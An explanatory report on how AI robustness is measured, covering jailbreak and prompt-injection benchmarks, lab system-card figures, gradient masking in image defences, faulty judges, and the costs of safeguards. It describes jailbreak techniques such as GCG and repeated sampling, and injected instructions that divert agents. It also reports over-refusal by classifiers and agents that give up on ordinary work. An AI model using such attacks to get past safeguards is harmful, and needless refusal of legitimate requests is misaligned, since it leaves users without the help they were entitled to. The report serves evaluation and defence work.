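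The goals come from 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, with 24 in each category of harm. The team started with about 12,000 public prompts and ran them on 12 systems. They kept requests to which at least two systems had responded unsafely, and favoured those that most systems had handled safely. Two reviewers then chose the final set from 75 candidates per category. This selection leaves room for attacks to increase unsafe responses, but the results therefore don't estimate how these systems respond to harmful requests in general.

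Each system receives every request in plain form and again after an attack has reworked it. The team implemented twelve known attacks and dropped one from the results because the judge couldn't handle it. It keeps the attacks and the reworked prompts private. The same judge assesses both sets of responses, and the difference between them is the *resilience gap*:

$$\text{resilience gap}=\text{safe rate on plain requests}-\text{safe rate under attack}$$

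Pairing matters because a raw attack success rate includes requests that would have worked without an attack. Across all eight systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. More than half of the unsafe rate under attack was therefore already present on plain requests.

| Category of harm | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack |
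|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
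| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All categories | 7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

The rate of unsafe responses varied most between categories when nobody was attacking. The systems almost never responded unsafely to plain requests about violent crime, but under attack the rate for that category was similar to the others. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack has more refusals to bypass in the categories where systems refuse most. Each category has only 192 responses to plain requests (24 requests to each of eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses. The automated judge also makes many mistakes, so small differences between rows mean little.

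Systems varied widely around this average. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the mean for the larger five was close to zero. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

The results can't distinguish between four possible explanations for how these three systems scored. The systems may have recognised the attacks and refused. They may have failed to understand the reworked requests, in which case a more capable successor could do worse. The judge may have failed to decode some harmful responses and passed them as safe. Or the systems may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless messages in the same style, which would inconvenience ordinary users.

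Attacks can still help against a system with a negative gap, because the benchmark averages over its attacks, while an attacker can choose the best one. The most effective category of attack drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average across the systems, while four other categories stayed below 15%. If one attack worked on every request and the other ten never did, the average would be 9%, but anyone who knew which attack to use would always succeed. The published results don't give the share of requests on which at least one attack worked, which is the figure a persistent attacker would care about most.

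MLCommons also converts unsafe rates into grades by dividing each system's rate by that of a reference system. The reference is the second-best of three smaller systems on plain requests. A system with at most half the reference rate is "Very Good", and one with at least three times the reference rate is "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which is an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. An unsafe rate of 6% would earn "Very Good" against a reference rate of 12% but only "Good" against one of 8%. A buyer who wants to know how often a system fails therefore needs the unsafe rate as well as the grade.

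### Testing agents on security and usefulness together

An *agent* is a system that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a programming environment. Tests of agents score both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds, because the easiest way for an agent to resist prompt injection is to do nothing. An email assistant that never opens a message can't fall for instructions hidden in one, but it is useless to its user.

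AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent ordinary tasks and puts hostile instructions in the material it has to read. It produces three rates: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, the share it completes under attack without doing anything the attacker wanted, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

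Suppose two email agents each handle 100 jobs containing a planted instruction (the numbers are invented). The first agent obeys the instruction 5 times and completes 88 jobs cleanly. The second obeys it once but completes 45 jobs, because it stops whenever a message looks odd. Measured by attack success alone, the second agent is five times better, but its users would have to do more than half of the work themselves and might well switch the protection off.

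The completion rate without attacks helps explain such a result. If the second agent completes 90 jobs when nobody interferes, an attacker can disrupt its work without taking control of it. If it completes only 46, the agent was not very useful to begin with, and the attacks made little difference.

An agent can complete the user's task and still fail to resist an attack. For example, it might write the inbox summary that the user asked for but also forward the inbox to a stranger. The user would see only a good summary, so a tester has to check what the agent did in its environment as well as what it told the user.

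An attack can also partly succeed. Maple and colleagues describe how WASP, a test for web agents, separates two stages of an attack. In the intermediate stage, the injection diverts the agent from the user's task, and in the final stage, the agent completes the attacker's task. Only the final stage does the harm the attacker intended, so its rate is the natural one for estimating losses. But a diverted agent may fail to finish the attacker's task only because it is bad at navigating websites. A more capable agent that was just as easy to divert would finish more often, so the intermediate rate gives an earlier warning.

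### The injection figures that laboratories publish

AI laboratories report tests of their new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives figures for injection attacks at 1, 10, 15 and 200 attempts. The figures are for Fable 5.1, the version available to the general public.

The comparison with other companies' models uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI security. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making unwanted payments. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. The figures for its predecessor, Fable 5, were 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%.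 Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within fifteen attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

Those attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also reports tests against attackers that improve with practice. Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker of this kind for coding and computer use. Each row below gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

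| Fable 5.1 test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The safeguards include probes that check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second program blocks actions that look dangerous.

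The combining rule makes a large difference to the results for the stronger coding attacker. The safeguards cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. The safeguards are therefore a large improvement for someone who meets one such attack, but they hardly help against an attacker who can try 200 times without penalty.

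Gray Swan trained this attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the test, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the target so well and risks detection with every attempt. Anthropic calls the result a stress test and doesn't expect attacks to succeed this often in practice. The 1.0% is best read as a figure for reused attacks, and the 36 out of 40 as a figure for a well-prepared attacker who is never interrupted.

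The figures also cover more than one model. When a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model responds instead. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and all the attacks that succeeded without safeguards were on those requests. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The 56.87% is therefore a poor measure of Fable 5.1, but users who are switched to the older model automatically are still exposed to its weaknesses.

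Anthropic's injection tables don't report how often the agent completed the user's task under attack, which the second of AgentDojo's rates measures. Without that figure, readers can't tell an agent that ignores a planted instruction and carries on from one that gives up.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, also treats jailbreaks and prompt injection separately, and it divides the jailbreak tests into static tests and multi-turn conversations. Both companies have since released newer models, Anthropic with Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 later that month. Older scores can't be assumed to apply to a new release, because resistance sometimes gets worse. According to a system card passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its two GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, and it then adjusted how they refuse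 high-risk requests.

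## When is a good robustness score wrong or impossible to compare?

A robustness score can be current and correctly calculated but still misleading. The attack may have been too weak, which makes the system look more robust than it is. The score may be compared with one that measures something different. The judge or the test items may be faulty, which can push the score either way. A perfect score may also be impossible, which makes a good system look worse than it is.

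### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. A defence can therefore get a high score by making the gradient useless, even if just as many altered images would fool the model. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model sees the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But larger changes within the budget can still push values over a rounding boundary, and some combination of them may fool the model. To search for one, an attacker can calculate the gradient without the rounding, since the rounded image is close to the original, and then test the result against the full defence.

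Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and described two other ways defences hide gradients. Some defences alter the image or the model at random, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Other defences pass the image through a long chain of repeated calculations, which makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large. An attacker can reformulate the search to avoid the chain.

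"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust against white-box attacks but had no proof. Seven of them relied on hidden gradients. Keeping to each paper's own threat model, the new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, and four fell to 0% accuracy. The other two defences used adversarial training. One of these, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack, which did not contradict its original claims.

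A very confident model can hide its gradient by accident, which is why AutoAttack includes a second loss. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for label *i*, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the other probabilities are practically zero and every term of the loss gradient vanishes. Multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000 can have this effect without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant. Their improved version of PGD, using the usual loss, still left the model with 79.67% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%. The full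 AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 40.22%.

Hidden gradients leave traces in the test results. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, none of which should appear if the attack is searching properly:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
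- Random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The same defence can score very differently under different attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, one defence kept 89.48% accuracy under a gradient attack with the usual loss, 35.82% under the gradient-free Square Attack, and 0% under a gradient attack with a different loss. Its original paper had reported 31.4%. Of the 49 models Croce and Hein re-tested, 13 scored more than 10 points below their published figures, and 8 of those scored more than 30 points below.

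AutoAttack can miss errors for similar reasons. For one RobustBench model in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), the lowest known accuracy came from a transfer attack, which creates the altered images using a different model.

### Why someone else should repeat the test

No fixed set of attacks can cover every design, so researchers began to test defences with adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although almost all the original papers had reported adaptive tests.

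Some developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have found an image that the model still classified correctly. The attacks that worked were simpler and used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how often defences fail. But a developer's statement that a defence survived adaptive attacks is weak evidence until somebody else has tried to break it.

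No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and the team concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. That may no longer be true. AI agents working from the code of real defences succeeded up to 21% of the time in a 2025 benchmark that Talluri describes, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

Researchers were still finding the same faults in 2025. Talluri cites work from that year that found hidden gradients in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under certain training settings. Other work found them in defences that clean up images with a generative model before classifying them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks on twelve language-model defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates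 near zero.

An attack can also be weak because of the software that runs it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by "optimality", which measures how close an attack's curve of accuracy against budget comes to the lowest curve that all the attacks achieved together. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The differences came from details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer who used the second library would have unknowingly overestimated their model's robustness.

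Mistakes can also make a defence look too weak. In 2024, Jie Zhang and colleagues reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the accuracy of one image defence to almost zero. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. Each round started from the image altered in the previous round, and the code measured the changes from there instead of from the original. The total change reached about 30/255 by the fourth round and could reach 160/255 by the twentieth.

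Zhang agreed with this assessment, and Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly. Fort had helped to design the defence, so he had a stake in the outcome. With the limit enforced, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, but he tested a stronger version of the defence than Zhang's team had attacked. Testers can easily guard against this error by publishing the altered images, so that anyone can measure the changes.

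### Success rates that count different things

Even with strong attacks and correct code, two attack success rates may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes its main example from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's team introduced a jailbreak that varies only the settings that control how a chatbot picks its words. They compared it with GCG, an established attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. On Llama 2 13B, the new method had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31.

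GCG got one response per request. The new method collected 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program passed the most promising one to the judge. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests on which at least one of 392 responses succeeded. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to one between two-year survival under one medical treatment and three-year survival under another. The figures don't show which jailbreak is better. A fairer test would also count GCG's best result over 392 of the 500 strings it builds for each request.

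The team also reran part of the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave others that had almost no chance before a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

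Repetition alone can do as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. In a separate test on the smaller Llama 2 7B, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues and sampled 50 responses to each, with high randomness and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu's team tried 17 jailbreaks on the same model, with about 50 attempts each. The best scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison is rough too. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 score for a new jailbreak should first show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

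Scores from image tests can also be hard to compare. Cinà and colleagues note that some papers report how often an attack succeeds when changes to the image are limited to a fixed size, while others report the median size of a successful change. Some attacks also restart or tune themselves many times, while others run once. In both fields, testers can address the problem by giving every method the same number of attempts and the same computing budget. They should also keep the result of each attempt, because readers can't calculate a single-attempt rate from a published best-of-392 score.

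### Judges that make mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both affect the score. Let *a* be the true share of responses that are harmful. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Harmful responses add TPR × *a* to the score and harmless ones add FPR × (1 − *a*), so on average

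$$\text{score}=\text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, half of each system's responses are harmful, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The counts below reproduce their result for 100 responses from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
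| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge flags its responses more readily. The judge's overall accuracy gives no hint of this. Someone who knows both error rates for each system can solve the formula for the true share:

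$$a=\frac{\text{score}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This correction gives 0.5 for both systems, and it matters most when a system is very safe. If only 1% of responses were harmful, the same error rates would produce scores of about 17% for system A and 31% for system B, and nearly all the flagged responses would be false alarms.

Judges used in practice can disagree enough to reverse the ranking of two models. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

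*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on a larger scale. The research team attacked four open-weight models and used an automated judge to flag harmful responses. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and found only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. The team also tested four other judges on a sample in which half the responses were harmful, and on average these judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. Because people labelled only flagged responses, the audit can't show how many harmful ones the first judge missed.

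False alarms most inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts, because every response gives the judge another chance to be wrong. The audit singles out Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, each with small random changes to the text. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses. Some of the 83% that Chouldechova's team got from plain repetition could therefore be due to judge error.

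Other judges miss many harmful responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a purpose-built classifier with three general chat models instructed to act as judges. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, although 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged were harmful. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful response often changed the chat models' verdict, so a system that apologises and then complies could get an excellent score.

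Both papers recommend correcting the success rate for the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful responses the judge misses. If a judge catches only 6% of harmful responses, the score is already far too low, and the correction lowers it further. Multiplying the score by the precision and dividing by the true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful responses the judge catches, corrects for both errors.

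The judge's precision also has to be measured on the system under test. For system B above it is 75%, since 45 of the 60 flagged responses are harmful. For a safer system, with only 1% of responses harmful, the same judge's precision would be about 3%, so a tester who used the 75% figure would badly overstate that system's danger.

A judge may give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues tested one jailbreak and counted an attempt as successful only if the judge returned ten "harmful" verdicts in a row. The success rate was 86% when the judge ran without randomness and 32% when it ran with randomness. The prompt set was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but fixing the judge's setting and reporting it takes no extra effort.

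### Requests that a chatbot should answer

Even with a perfect judge, a score will be inaccurate if the test includes the wrong requests. Chu's team wrote their 160 requests to breach the usage policies of large AI companies, but one in the "adult content" category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites charge for subscriptions. There is nothing wrong with answering either, yet the test counts each answer as a successful attack.

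Political requests had the same problem. Chu's team reported success rates above 0.80 on them for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests behind these rates and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

A high success rate before any attack is a good reason to read the test items. Without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of Chu's requests, and 80% to 94% in some categories. The 83% from plain repetition comes from these requests too, so it can't mean that the model did something harmful in 83% of cases. A developer could also improve the score by making the chatbot refuse harmless questions. To prevent this, testers can write down which rule a chatbot would break by complying with each item.

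### When nobody could score 100%

Image tests have the same kind of fault. Their robust accuracy scores depend on the assumption that a change within the budget never alters what a picture shows, which isn't always true for the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted curves to predict how robust accuracy would grow with more computing. The curves level off near 90%. To find out why, the team examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. Three people labelled these attacked images correctly about 64% of the time on average, clearly less often than the unaltered versions. Assuming that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the model had got right, the team estimated a human score of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set.

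The team also had GPT-4 label the images. They classed an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers recognised the original object, or if one person recognised it with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clearly. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model, because the attack had in effect turned the object into a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

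The curves and the human test both give about 90%, but neither estimate is firm. All three people in the human test belonged to the research team. Nobody checked whether people get the other 7,371 images right, and any mistakes there would lower the human score. The attack also targeted the model, so 90% doesn't measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them. The curves extend far beyond any existing model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model.

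Later evidence is informal. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images, with a short list of labels to choose from. Most people chose the same labels as the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. Two hand-picked images can't show how often this happens.

If the estimates are roughly right, the gap between 73.71% and 100% overstates how much the model could still improve. It could still improve a lot, since it is wrong on about one in five valid images, compared with about one in 28 for people. Removing invalid images also makes scores harder to compare, because an attack on another model would make different images invalid. Two such scores are comparable only if the testers used the same rule to remove images.

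### What a score has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring, compare only like quantities, check that the test items belong in the test, and report the judge's errors for each system and attack. Together with the lessons from image tests, this means that a score needs to come with:

- the exact version of the system and the safeguards in use
- the threat model
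- the attack, the software that ran it, and what the testers did to adapt it to this system
- the number of attempts at each item and the rule for combining them
- the number and source of the items, and why each counts as a failure
- the judge's true and false positive rates on this system's responses
- the best score that a perfect system could get.

For a chatbot, such a statement might begin as follows (the details are invented): "We tested version 2 with its input filter on. Attackers who had studied the filter, but could see only the chatbot's responses, made 50 attempts at each of 200 requests for things that a named rule forbids. At least one attempt succeeded for 10 of the requests, and people checked every response." Unlike "5%" alone, this lets a reader work out which other scores are comparable. It also shows how small the test was. Ten successes in 200 are compatible with a true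 rate from about 2% to 9%, so a rival that scored 7% on the same test might be at least as safe.

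## What does a higher score cost in ordinary use, and when is it worth paying?

Most people who use an AI system never attack it, but a defence can make the system worse for them. A more robust image classifier may mislabel more ordinary photographs, and a more robust chatbot may refuse more harmless questions. Robust accuracy and attack success rates don't measure these errors and refusals. Whether a defence is worth having depends on how much worse it makes ordinary use, what share of inputs are attacks, and how much damage a successful attack does.

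### Why robustness can lower accuracy

The best-known explanation is a toy example from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). In a version with convenient numbers, a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using 101 measurements. One is reliable and gives the correct value, +1 for a cat or −1 for a dog, 95% of the time. The other hundred are weak. Each averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, but varies so much from animal to animal (with a standard deviation of 1) that its sign is right only about 62% of the time.

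Together, the weak measurements are better than the reliable one. The average of all hundred still centres on +0.3 for cats, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker can change every measurement by up to 0.6, the weak measurements of a cat can be shifted to centre on −0.3, just like a dog's, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 0.1%. The reliable measurement only moves from 1 to 0.4, which still has the right sign. A classifier that uses only this measurement is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so making the classifier robust lowers its clean accuracy by 4.9 points.

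Combining the measurements more cleverly doesn't avoid the problem. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak measurements when they contradict the reliable one, and the attacker can create those contradictions. Tsipras's team proved that if the reliable measurement is right with probability *q*, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ*q*/(1 − *q*). In this example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't have more than 19% robust accuracy.

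Real models seem to face something similar. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) attributes the lower accuracy of robust models to the weak but useful signals they give up.

The usual reply is that the toy classifier has only one reliable measurement, but a photograph may contain many. Suppose more data or a better architecture let the classifier find three reliable measurements, each independently right 95% of the time. A majority vote among them would be right 99.3% of the time, and the attacker couldn't flip any of them. The accuracy lost to robustness would fall from 4.9 percentage points to 0.6.

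Results so far partly support this reply. According to Bunzel, robust models for ImageNet averaged 62.56% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.54% to 91.00%. The gap fell from 25 points to just under 14. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's best model relied on 300 million synthetic images, and another model, MixedNUTS, came within 4.27 points of the best ordinary one by blending a robust classifier with an ordinary one. But a gap remains, and we can't tell from the toy argument how much of it is unavoidable.

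### How much accuracy do image classifiers lose?

Papers on new defences usually compare them with older defences, so readers can't see what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel built VanillaBench, published in July 2026, to provide that comparison. It compares the clean accuracy of each of the 186 robust models on RobustBench's four main lists with that of several ordinary models. The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

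| Dataset and budget | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture | Against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

Comparisons between models with the same or a similar architecture come closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and they show average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. A classifier that loses 7.6 points, going from 96% to 88.4% accuracy, makes almost three times as many mistakes.

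Many of the matches are rough. For 94 of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the same architecture and used a related architecture instead. For example, the large WideResNet-70-16 is paired with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which probably makes the accuracy loss from robustness look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 list also trained on extra data, which can hide some of the loss.

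However, someone who chose a good robust model today would probably lose less accuracy than the table's averages, which include models from as early as 2018. The newest model dates from 2024. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 list are 5.85 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which is about half the average loss.

The apparent loss of accuracy also depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. MeanSparse, the model with the highest AutoAttack score on the main CIFAR-10 list, has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 1.2 points below the ordinary model on RobustBench's leaderboard but 5.9 points below the best ordinary model of any architecture, at 99.5%. The right comparison for a buyer is with the model they would otherwise use.

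### What do chatbot users pay?

Developers can make a chatbot harder to jailbreak by adding *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses and block those that look dangerous. These classifiers cause *false refusals*, in which they block ordinary users' legitimate requests. They also need computing power, which can raise prices or make users wait longer.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested an early Anthropic system by offering rewards to anyone who could find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 people made serious attempts, and nobody succeeded. But the system would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

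A later version had much smaller drawbacks in ordinary use. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 more refusals) and needed 23.7% more computing. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But these attempts came from an automated program, and this version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma's team used the improved method for the original, broader set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure and the evidence from human attackers therefore come from different systems, and quoting them together would make the defence look better than either test showed.

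*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that better engineering can improve security and further reduce the burden on users, much as better data and architectures do for image classifiers. The team first built a classifier that reads each response together with the request. It catches coded answers that look innocent on their own, but it took about 50% more compute than the older design. To reduce this, the team added a lightweight first check for all traffic and sent only suspicious conversations to a better classifier. In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a simple calculation on internal signals the chatbot already produces. This version used over 40 times less compute than the classifier the team built first, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight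 target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Even if only 0.05% of conversations are flagged, or one in 2,000, some users can be flagged far more often than average. If one conversation in 1,000 were about laboratory chemistry, and all the flags fell on those, half of the chemistry conversations would be flagged.

### Answers from a weaker model

With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic replaced many refusals with answers from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered when a classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes justified interventions, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. It isn't comparable with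 the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers covered more topics.

Anthropic made the biology classifier so broad that most questions in the subject triggered it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to another model during launch week, although the same question soon got a normal answer.

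Independent tests give some idea of what users lost because of the safeguards. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks, about three times the limit Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the 5.2-point difference is only a rough measure of the loss.

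Some of these cases are classifier mistakes, but others are intended. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this a "safety margin". In a July post, Anthropic listed debugging among the harmless uses that Fable 5 should allow. It put scanning publicly accessible computer systems in a "low-risk" category, a large part of which it knowingly blocked. Better classifiers can reduce the mistakes, but Anthropic would have to accept more risk to remove the deliberate blocks.

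The margin can also grow suddenly. In June, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic suspended it for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. The direct gain in security was therefore small, and programmers were interrupted more often. The larger benefit was that the model became available again.

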